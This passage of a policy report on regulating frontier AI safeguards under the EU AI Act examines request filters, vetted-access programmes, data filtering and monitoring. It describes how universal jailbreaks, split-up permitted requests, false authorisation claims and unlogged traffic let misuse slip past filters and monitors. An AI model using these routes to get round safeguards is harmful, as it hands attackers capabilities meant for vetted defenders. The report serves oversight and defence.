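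Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with the weaker Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks came close to measuring *H* and *F*, at least for someone who asks directly. To complete the comparison, Anthropic would need to add the best open-weight model and let testers combine answers from both. In biology, the only comparable evidence is one trial with people, and open-weight models have probably since matched the models it tested.

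Even a filter that makes a difference for only a few months can be worthwhile if defenders use the time. In cybersecurity, they can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equivalent model without filters. Defenders have fewer quick fixes in biology, because developing a vaccine or improving hospital defences can take much longer than a few months.

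## Which other safeguards cover what request filters miss?

The most important addition to a request filter is vetted access, because it lets the provider take into account who is asking. A provider that has checked a security tester's employer can allow the tester's request for an exploit and refuse the same request from others. Providers can't vet people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, so that use needs other safeguards.

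| What a request filter misses | Safeguard that could help | State of the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people whose requests look like ordinary professional work | Vetted access | Large effect on what a model will do, but little evidence on misuse prevented |
| Permissible answers that someone combines | Vetted access, or products that return only certain results | Simulations and argument, no field data |
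| Weaknesses that people find after launch | Delayed or staged release | A few recent releases, with no comparison group |
| Help from open-weight models | Removing hazardous training data | Experiments on small models |
| Help that someone has already obtained | DNA synthesis screening and software patching | Clear mechanism, uneven coverage |

Monitoring across requests also narrows the first two gaps, within the limits of what a provider can link and may lawfully keep.

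### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic announced on 1 September 2026, have identical parameters. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can directly use Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, the older Opus 4.8 model usually answers it, as with Fable 5.

Permission to use Mythos greatly increases what a user can do. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser, Mythos 5.1 without safeguards produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so it overstates what would work on an ordinary computer. Anthropic also judged that the unfiltered model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon.

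This arrangement lets a company train one model and decide how much of it each customer account can use. But then only Fable's filter keeps the public from using Mythos's abilities, so anyone who found a universal jailbreak for Fable could get much of what is meant only for vetted customers.

OpenAI also has specialised cyber models that only approved customers can use, so jailbreaking a public model doesn't give access to them. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is built on the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, so the public model probably has some of the same ability.

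### How providers check users and limit their permission

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. An organisation applies through a form, and an outside company, Persona, verifies the business. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, so a thief who steals only a password can't get into the account.

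Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers to Daybreak's two:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it permits | Main checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models | Identity or business verification |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development, with fewer refusals on Astra | Separate approval and stronger verification |
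| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws | Identity or business verification and secure sign-in |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Evidence of security work, background checks, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Review with the US government, up to 25 users |

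Astra normally keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, but by late November OpenAI had made an exception for those whose organisation also has Red approval. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the user needs Red access. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval, and by default its API accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has listed in advance.

Approved users still face restrictions. OpenAI's models may refuse some higher-risk work, and Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

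OpenAI leaves the extra permission off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, people who sign in through ChatGPT must also switch it on before making a request, so most everyday work still goes through the standard safeguards. Anthropic limits the number of users in its two higher tiers. If an organisation on its developer platform exceeds the limit, all the organisation's workspaces lose the special access until the number falls.

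By default, both companies grant access only for internal work. Without that rule, one approved firm could pass requests from thousands of unchecked customers to the model. Anthropic makes exceptions for services in which the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. To detect such activity, it generally requires approved users to let it retain their data, by default for 30 days on Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers who are already exempt from this requirement can keep their exemption for internal use. As a result, Anthropic may have little stored data to investigate for some of the users with the fewest filters.

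### Approved users who turn out to be a risk

An approved user may be dishonest, or someone else may take over an honest user's account. Suppose 500 organisations have 40 approved users each. If one user in 1,000 is dishonest or has their account taken over, 20 accounts can be used to misuse the model with its safeguards loosened. Caps on users and checks that are hard to fake both reduce that number.

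The checks vary in strength. Anthropic can look up a company in a public register and can make an access key expire after seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. For background checks and control of employees' devices, it asks the organisation to attest that the measures are in place. This attestation gives Anthropic grounds to remove a customer who lied, but it doesn't show that the measures work.

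Vetting also can't establish what a person will do next. A tester with permission to attack one network may ask for help attacking another. Anthropic requires some testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the model usually can't check this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. This is a weakness in a model meant for users who face fewer restrictions, because the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign posed as defensive testers.

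To pass vetting, that group would have needed a convincing business, qualified staff and secure accounts, not just a plausible story in a chat. A state-backed group may be able to supply all of these, but it would leave more evidence and risk losing its access. Providers have not published how many approved users they have removed for misuse. Their formal risk evaluations also cover vetted programmes less consistently than public releases, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

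### Defenders who don't get in

A defender without approval may lose most of a model's value for some tasks, such as writing the proof-of-concept exploits in OpenAI's test of Astra. An independent researcher who wants to confirm a serious flaw has the same legitimate need as a bank's security team, but individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. Many defenders already faced high refusal rates across companies' models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

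Small testing firms that lack the usual accreditations can still qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access. They need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or similar document. These requirements are reasonable evidence of real work, but they exclude new firms and skilled people who never took the exams. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, which is still a long time during a cyberattack. It aims to decide on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has made those decisions slower.

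Providers can help some of these defenders by limiting what a product returns, which reduces the need to vet each user closely. Claude Security, a code scanner that runs on Mythos, gives customers a description of a flaw or a suggested patch. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, the scanner rejects requests to carry out an attack, and a person must approve each fix. Customers therefore have much less opportunity to collect the pieces of an attack than in an open-ended chat. They still learn where the flaw is, which could help an attacker who scans someone else's code.

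### European users and American decisions

The best models with vetted access come from American companies, so European defenders depend on decisions made in the United States. On 12 June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had to shut both models down for everyone, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains.

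About 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access to Mythos, a few days before the controls ended on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The US government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

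Better identity checks might let Anthropic keep serving Americans under a future restriction while cutting off Europeans. That would leave Europe worse off than a general shutdown, which Washington would have a reason to end quickly. Even without a new order, a European company that tests power grids needs a review involving the US government to get Specialized Access.

These programmes don't generally exclude Europeans. Before the June dispute, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing, its early-access scheme for defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. But a European hospital or grid operator that builds its defences around such a model has to plan for losing it at short notice.

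### Removing hazardous material before training

A developer can also remove hazardous texts, such as detailed work on making pathogens more dangerous, before training a model. Users can then extract less from the model, whether through a jailbreak or a long series of permissible questions. The safeguard also stays in place when someone downloads an open-weight model, because it doesn't depend on a server.

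Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the filtering of training data in 2025 by training models of about seven billion parameters from scratch. Compared with unfiltered models, the filtered ones knew much less about biological threats and did about as well on other subjects. Further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text largely failed to restore the missing knowledge. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, so the method may help less with a model that can search the web.

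It is unclear how well the method would work on a much larger model, which might reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from general science. The method also seems better suited to biology than to cybersecurity, because a developer can leave a small body of specialised virology out of the training data, but a model that can repair software has to understand how software fails.

Removing hazardous material from the training data also conflicts with vetted access when both versions of a product share the same parameters. If Anthropic removed advanced virology from Fable's training data, the vetted scientists who use Mythos would lose access to that knowledge too. To avoid this, Anthropic would have to train a second model or add the knowledge later for approved users. Anthropic reports that it cleaned and filtered the training data for these models, but doesn't specify whether it removed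 hazardous biology.

### Delaying or staging a release

A staged release gives a small group access before everyone else. Fewer people can exploit an undiscovered weakness during that time, and defenders can use the model before most attackers have it. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept access to the model restricted. Nine weeks later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with filters that allowed it to offer the model to the public.

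OpenAI took a similar approach in August. It slowed work on Astra because of the model's advances in cybersecurity, and within days gave vetted defenders the less capable GPT-5.6-Cyber. The defenders could start looking for flaws while OpenAI prepared Astra's safeguards.

These cases show that companies can delay a release even under commercial pressure, but not how many attacks the delays prevented. Testing with a small group is also limited, because a wider group of users will try things that the first group didn't. Anthropic restricted access to Fable 5's predecessor for weeks, but still had to fix the June bypass soon after Fable 5's public launch.

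Delaying a release is most useful if the provider uses the time. A nine-week head start could use up a quarter to half of the estimated four-to-eight-month lag of open-weight models, and the rest of that lag is available only if the public version's filters work. Whether to delay matters more for an open-weight release, because the developer can't recall the files if it finds a problem later.

### Controls outside the model

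Someone who has a complete set of dangerous answers may still need materials, equipment or a vulnerable target. Controls at that stage work regardless of which model the person used or how many accounts they had.

Many biological projects require made-to-order DNA. Before shipping it, a supplier can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. Many suppliers do this voluntarily, but if others don't, a customer refused by one company can order from another. This is the main argument for legally requiring all suppliers to screen orders. Screening won't stop projects that don't need ordered DNA, and it doesn't apply to most chemical weapons.

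The EU had no such common duty in force in autumn 2026, and national rules on screening differed or didn't exist. The European Commission proposed one on 16 December 2025 as part of the European Biotech Act, a regulation meant mainly to make Europe's health biotechnology industry more competitive. The proposal would require screening and reporting for "biotechnology products of concern", according to the legislative tracker BILL. An annex lists the technologies and synthetic sequences it would control. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, welcomed that part of the proposal.

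The screening rules have advanced slowly. On 16 June 2026, EU health ministers agreed their position on a companion directive but only held a first debate on the regulation that contains the rules, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. APA-OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that an Austrian parliamentary committee was still discussing the act as a proposal on 7 October. Austria's regions objected to giving the Commission more powers. An AI provider therefore can't assume that every European DNA supplier must screen its orders, and should count screening in its risk estimate only to the extent that suppliers actually do it.

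In cybersecurity, the equivalent control is to patch the vulnerable software. Firefox 148 fixed the flaws used in Anthropic's test, so the 245 exploits that Mythos 5.1 wrote for version 147 don't work against an updated browser. The patch blocks these exploits whether an attacker got them through a jailbreak, by combining separate answers or from an open-weight model.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of the process. But AI can find flaws faster than volunteer maintainers can review the fixes, and a patch protects only the people who install it. Old industrial equipment may go years without an update, so a provider should be careful about assuming that patching protects a power station as well as it protects a browser.

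### When layers multiply protection

How much additional safeguards lower the miss rate depends on whether they fail on the same cases.

If two layers of safeguards would each miss 10% of 1,000 harmful attempts, the first stops 900 and lets 100 through. If the second fails independently of the first, it stops 90 of those 100, and ten attempts (1%) succeed. If it misses exactly the same attempts as the first, it stops none of them, and 10% still succeed.

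More generally, if ρ is the correlation between the failures of these two layers, the combined miss rate is:

1% + 9% × ρ

If two layers each miss 10% of attempts and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of attempts get past both. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to 1.9%, which almost doubles the number of successful attempts, and a perfect correlation raises it to 10%. A provider that tests each layer separately will measure the same 10% miss rates in all of these cases. To find out how well the layers work together, it has to run the same attempts against the whole system and count how many get past both.

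The calculation also assumes that either layer can stop an attempt. In a two-stage filter like Fable 5.1's, the second stage examines only what the first flags. If each stage missed 10% of the harmful requests it examined, the filter would stop 90% of 90%, or 81%, and miss 19%. Anthropic can compensate by making the first stage very sensitive.

Safeguards that check the same text are likely to miss the same misuse. A model's trained refusals and a separate classifier may both block a plain request for help making a weapon, but both are designed to allow permissible requests, so neither will stop someone who assembles a dangerous capability from the answers to those requests. Adding a third filter with the same policy would not help. Identity checks and screening by DNA suppliers rely on different information, so they have a better chance of stopping what the filters allowed.

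Even those layers aren't fully independent. A team led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI design tools could produce variants of known toxins that DNA screening software missed, and the software's makers improved it in response. An advance in AI can therefore weaken a control outside the model while making the model itself more dangerous. Vetted access is tied to the filter by design, because a provider that approves an account also loosens the filter for it. A criminal who takes over that account gets past the identity check and faces a weaker filter.

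## What should the AI Office require from providers?

The AI Office should ask each provider how much harm a person could do with its model while the safeguards are working. To judge this, the Office needs to know what people can achieve with the answers the filter allows, how soon the provider would notice misuse, and which customers it doesn't monitor, as well as the filter's miss rate. The Office can request most of this evidence under its existing powers.

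### The evidence to ask for

| Evidence | What the provider would submit | What the Office would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse scenarios that span many requests | Who the person is, how much time and how many accounts they have, and which steps the provider's policy permits | Whether the risk estimate covers capability assembly |
| Tests scored on completed tasks | How often testers finish a harmful task, or a safe substitute, with the safeguards on, with them off, and with open-weight models alone | How much uplift remains |
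| Miss and false-block rates with uncertainty | Sample sizes, intervals, who chose the requests, and results for each subject and group of users | How reliable the filter is and whom it obstructs |
| Time from misuse to detection | Results of planted test campaigns, including those that staff never noticed | Whether the provider could step in before a person finishes |
| Coverage of customers exempt from logging | The share of sensitive traffic that leaves no stored history, and what replaces monitoring there | How much of the service the monitors don't reach |
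| Conditions that trigger withdrawal | A measurable trigger, a deadline and the person who decides | Whether the provider will act if a safeguard fails |

Parts of this list resemble recommendations in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI recommends that companies publish results on shared benchmarks, including false-block rates and a breakdown by type of biological risk. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards for different customers. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly test the safeguards in the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. The rows on detection and exempt customers address part of that gap.

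A miss rate can mislead if the provider doesn't say how many tests it ran. Suppose a filter blocks all of 1,000 harmful requests. The measured miss rate is zero, but if the requests were independent, the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. (After *n* independent tests without a failure, the upper 95% limit is about 3/*n*.) Test writers often produce many versions of a few ideas, so the requests may not be independent. If the 1,000 requests consist of 20 ideas in 50 versions each, and results for the same idea have a correlation of 0.2, the test is worth only about 93 independent requests:

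1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 93

The upper limit then rises to about 3.2%, more than ten times as high.

Detection times can also mislead, because they leave out the campaigns that nobody found. Suppose a provider's testers plant 20 misuse campaigns in ordinary traffic without warning the monitoring staff, who find 12 of them within 90 days. The median detection time for those 12 might be four days, but that figure ignores the other eight. The provider should therefore report how many of all 20 it had found after a day, a week and a month, and how much of the task the tester had finished by the time each campaign was found. A warning on day four is of little use if the work took three days.

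Exempting customers from monitoring can substantially lower the overall detection rate. If monitors catch 80% of campaigns in the traffic they cover, but 40% of the relevant traffic comes from customers with zero-retention contracts, the provider will catch about 48% of all campaigns, assuming misuse is equally common in both kinds of traffic. If people who intend harm prefer the unlogged service, the figure will be lower.

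The Code already requires a provider to state when its justification would no longer hold. The Office could also ask for a specific commitment to withdraw a capability, such as limiting it to vetted customers within two days if outside testers complete more than a fifth of the harmful tasks. Someone also has to be responsible for that decision. In its October report on the Code's rules for risk responsibilities, the European Commission distinguishes oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider could name who holds each of these roles for its filters.

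### A Model Report with only single-request results

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer and based it mainly on the Code's safety chapter. An invented Model Report can similarly be used to work out which claims a set of results would support.

Suppose a company wants to release a hosted model that, without safeguards, could substantially help with cyberattacks and with making known biological weapons. Its Model Report contains the following results:

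- The filter missed 4 of 2,000 prohibited requests (0.2%), each sent in a new conversation.
- It blocked 100 of 50,000 harmless requests (0.2%).
- Outside testers spent 500 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none.
- The company reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter. It keeps logs for 30 days, except for customers with zero-retention contracts.

The company concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable.

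| Claim the company might make | Do the results support it? | What the Office could ask next |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops at least 99% of requests like those in the test | Yes, if the requests were independent; the 95% interval for the miss rate is then about 0.05% to 0.5% | Who chose the requests, and how many distinct ideas do they cover? |
| The filter rarely obstructs honest users | On average, yes, but some professions could fare much worse | What is the false-block rate for working biologists and security testers? |
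| Nobody can reliably bypass the filter | No, only that these testers didn't in 500 hours | What skills and access did they have, and how fast does the company repair a bypass? |
| People can't assemble a dangerous capability from permitted answers | No, because nobody tested this | How often can testers complete a whole task? |
| Staff would notice a long campaign | No, because reviews begin with blocked requests, which such a campaign may not produce | How many planted campaigns did staff find, and when? |
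| The remaining risk is acceptable | Not yet | What uplift remains, and what result would make the company withdraw the model? |

The biggest gap is the claim about permitted answers, which the company can test directly in cybersecurity. Suppose it chooses programming tasks that its filter refuses when someone asks for them outright, and has three groups of testers make 60 attempts each in a closed environment. The first group has only the best open-weight model and succeeds in 9 attempts (15%). The other two groups also have the company's model. The group with its safeguards on succeeds in 27 (45%), and the group with them off succeeds in 48 (80%).

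The safeguards therefore reduce the success rate by 35 percentage points, but testers with the safeguarded model still succeed 30 points more often than testers without the model. With 60 attempts in each group, the 95% interval for that gap is roughly 15 to 45 points. The filter misses only 0.2% of prohibited requests, yet it still leaves attackers with a substantial advantage, at least on these tasks.

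The company could respond by restricting the relevant capability to vetted customers, or it could argue that real attackers face obstacles that the test left out. If the second group had completed only 10 of 60 tasks, the safeguarded model would have added little to what people could already do, and the Office could reasonably conclude that request-level filtering was adequate for that risk.

Biology is harder to test in this way. The 2025 laboratory trial was too small to settle how much AI helped novices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each of two groups. That is about 860 in total, more than five times the 153 in the 2025 trial. The Office can't reasonably expect a trial that large for every release. It could ask for written planning tests each time and encourage companies to fund a large laboratory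 trial together every year or two.

### What others have proposed

GovAI published nine more recommendations in October 2026, this time on how providers should manage biological risk under the AI Act. It argues that the Code leaves them too much discretion. Their evaluations are hard to compare, and the Office has little insight into how providers respond to new findings. GovAI gives priority to five changes:

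- evaluating the risks of programmes that give trusted users more access
- setting up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release
- reporting how well safeguards perform and withstand misuse
- linking each capability threshold to a named response
- reporting biological uplift in a standard format

The standard uplift format would be especially useful because the Office could compare what people achieve with different companies' models. The recommendation on safeguard performance needs more detail because the company in the example could meet it with its single-request results.

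GovAI also belongs to a consortium that the AI Office has hired to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to SecureBio (2026), another member. This gives the Office access to experts, but those experts could gain work if the Office required more testing. SecureBio chose requests for a test of GPT-6 Astra's refusals, so the Office must decide how closely an evaluator can work with a provider and still count as independent. It has begun to address this, and in July it discussed with 19 organisations a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and their freedom from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

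In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Martino Lena proposes that the Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which a company makes a value judgement about safety. The next revision of the Code would require providers to disclose what they chose at each point and why, without prescribing the choices. In one of her examples, OpenAI counted Astra as able to do any task it refused in capability tests, preferring to overestimate a dangerous ability rather than miss one. She considers this defensible but objects that OpenAI did not have to identify it as a choice.

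For filters, a provider decides which requests count as harmful, whether a partial answer counts as a refusal, and whether blocking an honest penetration tester is an error. If every provider had to disclose these decisions in the same form, the Office could tell when two miss rates measure different things. But a provider could disclose every decision and still have weak safeguards.

Hungary has proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would work inside the companies, take part in development and testing, and could slow or stop a model, according to Bede's article *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary also called, in an October paper, for security-cleared independent evaluators and for national contact points in case a provider loses control of a model. Finland and Estonia have asked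 for an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

Experts on site could see failed tests that a company left out of its Model Report. But the proposal seems designed mainly to address loss of control, and people who observe a model's training may learn little about what customers do with it months later. To assess filters, the experts would also need to work with the staff who review accounts. They might come to rely on the reviewers' explanations, which is a common problem when inspectors stay in one place for a long time.

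On 16 November the European Group on Ethics and the Chief Scientific Advisors, who both advise the European Commission, issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice and that the EU must be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. They would let lower-risk uses advance faster but require stronger testing and safeguards for uses that are high-risk or hard to reverse. They also want companies to learn from near misses. For a provider that filters requests, that could mean reporting an account that obtained most of the parts of a dangerous task before anyone stopped it, even if no harm followed.

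### What the Office can demand now

| Route | What it could achieve |
|---|---|
| Existing powers | Disclosure of scenarios, test data, detection times and logging exemptions; tests by the Office itself; an order to reduce a risk |
| Guidance on the current Code | A statement that risk scenarios should include capability assembly; a common reporting format; a checklist for safeguards |
| A revised Code | Martino Lena's taxonomy; a fixed set of tests for every signatory |
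| New law | EU teams with the power to stop a model during development; compulsory exchange of misuse warnings between companies |

It is unclear whether the Office can use an Article 91 request for information to make a provider run a new experiment. The company in the example might truthfully reply that it has no results on completed tasks. The Office could then tell the company that its justification for release is incomplete, or run the test itself under Article 92. A law-firm note, Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, describes an Article 92 evaluation as a possible next step when the information gathered is insufficient.

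The Office could also avoid many individual disputes by publishing guidance. The Commission's October report on risk responsibilities is a useful precedent because it analyses what the existing text requires and provides a detailed checklist without changing the Code. A similar document on safeguards could explain that a risk estimate should include capability assembly. But guidance can only interpret the Code, so the Office probably couldn't use it to impose new requirements, such as a minimum period for keeping logs.

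GovAI notes that some of its recommendations depend on new guidance or a revised Code. Revising the Code would take longer, and companies could decline to sign the new version, though they would still have to comply with the Act.

Hungary's resident team would most likely need new legislation, because the power to halt any model in development is much broader than the Commission's current power. Even on its own reading, the Commission can act on a model in testing only if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier explains in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

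The EU shelved separate rules on AI liability that would have made it easier to hold providers responsible for harm. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, also warn that this leaves gaps in the law. Liability rules could give companies a financial reason to run completed-task tests before anyone asked for them.

### What providers say and have promised

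Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. A self-assessment like this can help the Office find the relevant policies, but the Office needs test results to judge whether the safeguards work.

Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have also published their own safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies describe how the companies will evaluate severe risks and which safeguards they will use. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, noted in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) that these policies list general safeguards, such as refusal training and monitoring, but don't specify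 which of them suit biological risks. A provider can therefore follow its policy without showing that it chose the right safeguard for those risks.

Regulators may be to blame for some of the vagueness. AI companies have asked for clearer guidance on compliance, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage*. The Office has not published a standard test they could run.

The companies made further promises on 9 November, when President Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits participants to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. Developers also agreed to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews. Their evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into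 a public directory.

That directory could give outsiders more information than the Code does, since providers send their Model Reports to the AI Office. But the Paris Call does much less to hold companies to their promises, because it has no published timetable or penalties, and no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety organisation, said the Call "lacks teeth". Stanciuc names ten signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, though Libnanews counts seven. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Google and Meta must still comply with the AI Act for any model that falls within its scope.

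Lawmakers can also require outside audits. Illinois has an audit law for AI, and the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act, its law on illegal content and other online risks. An audit's usefulness depends on the questions the auditor has to answer. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the platform audits don't establish whether companies keep their users safe. Similarly, an AI audit that only confirmed that a filter's miss rate was 0.2% wouldn't establish whether the filter adequately prevents misuse.

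### Objections to stricter requirements

Completed-task tests cost more than automated lists of questions. In the cybersecurity example, if each of the 180 attempts took a tester 40 hours at €100 an hour, the company would pay €720,000. That is a lot for a start-up but little for a company that can afford to train one of the most capable models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that under the Code, a company that shows its largest model is safe may be able to rely on that work for smaller models with similar safeguards. The Office should be careful about accepting this for filters, though, because OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 models resisted far fewer jailbreak attempts than Astra did.

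The Office has limited resources and can't read a thousand pages from every provider for every release. It could concentrate on the capabilities for which a provider relies most on its filters. Shared methods would also help if they let a regulator in one country use an evaluator's results from another. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and others belong to an international network of public bodies that coordinates this kind of work.

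If the Office asks how quickly a provider detects misuse, users' privacy could suffer, because the easiest way to improve a detection rate is often to store more conversations. The Office can reduce this risk by accepting other safeguards that achieve the same result, such as vetted access, and by requiring evidence that a longer retention period catches more misuse. Providers can also measure detection with planted test campaigns, without showing the Office's evaluators any real customer's messages.

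Providers can also cite privacy to argue against measures they would rather avoid. In this year's platform audits, Pornhub argued that site-wide age checks would create privacy risks and push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. One auditor's view of age checks doesn't settle what AI companies should do, but it shows that general claims about privacy or users moving to less safe services may not be enough. The AI Office should require providers that make either argument to support it with evidence.

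AI companies may also object that their methods are trade secrets. The law requires the Commission to protect confidential information it obtains, and most of the evidence on the list is about results rather than designs. A company can report that staff caught 12 of 20 planted campaigns without revealing how its classifier works. The objection is stronger when evaluators need access to a model's internal workings or parameters, because a leak could help someone copy the model or remove its safeguards. In those cases, the evaluators could work on the provider's premises, and Hungary's idea of clearing them in advance makes sense.

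Publishing too much could also help attackers, for example by showing them which subject a company's filter handles worst. The Office should therefore receive the full results, while the public version could omit the prompts, the successful bypasses and any breakdown that exposes a weakness the company hasn't fixed. But complete secrecy would withhold information that is safe to publish. After its covert tests, the US Government Accountability Office could have said, without publishing any prompts, whether its investigators had combined permissible answers or found ordinary filter failures.

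The argument about open-weight models is harder to answer. If hosted models become too restrictive, some users will switch to models without filters, and the provider will lose its chance to notice them. As Arab 48 explains, publishing a model under an open licence doesn't automatically exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties. But the Office can't recall files that people have already downloaded.

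The completed-task test needs a group that uses only open-weight models, to measure what people could still do if filtering drove them to switch. If that group does almost as well as people with the unfiltered hosted model, the Office should not insist on stricter filtering for the risk being tested. If the group does much worse, the provider can't cite such switching as a reason to avoid stricter filtering.

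Finally, the Code requires a provider to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the provider can change who gets a capability as well as how it filters requests. Providers could object that no company can meet such a standard. They would be right if the Office made either of two demands that the Code doesn't make. One is a filter with no universal jailbreaks, since the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The other is that a provider stop every case of capability assembly across accounts it can't link, while barely inconveniencing anyone.

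Nobody has agreed how much remaining uplift is acceptable, and the Office would be unwise to choose a number before it has comparable results. It could require evidence first, then publish minimum expectations after examining several companies' reports. Those expectations could vary with the attacker, as in the "safeguard levels" GovAI has sketched for judging whether protections are adequate against different kinds of people. A provider might have to show that its safeguards stop most novices, but not that they would stop a state programme. If it couldn't show this for one capability, it could restrict that capability to vetted users and release the rest of the model.
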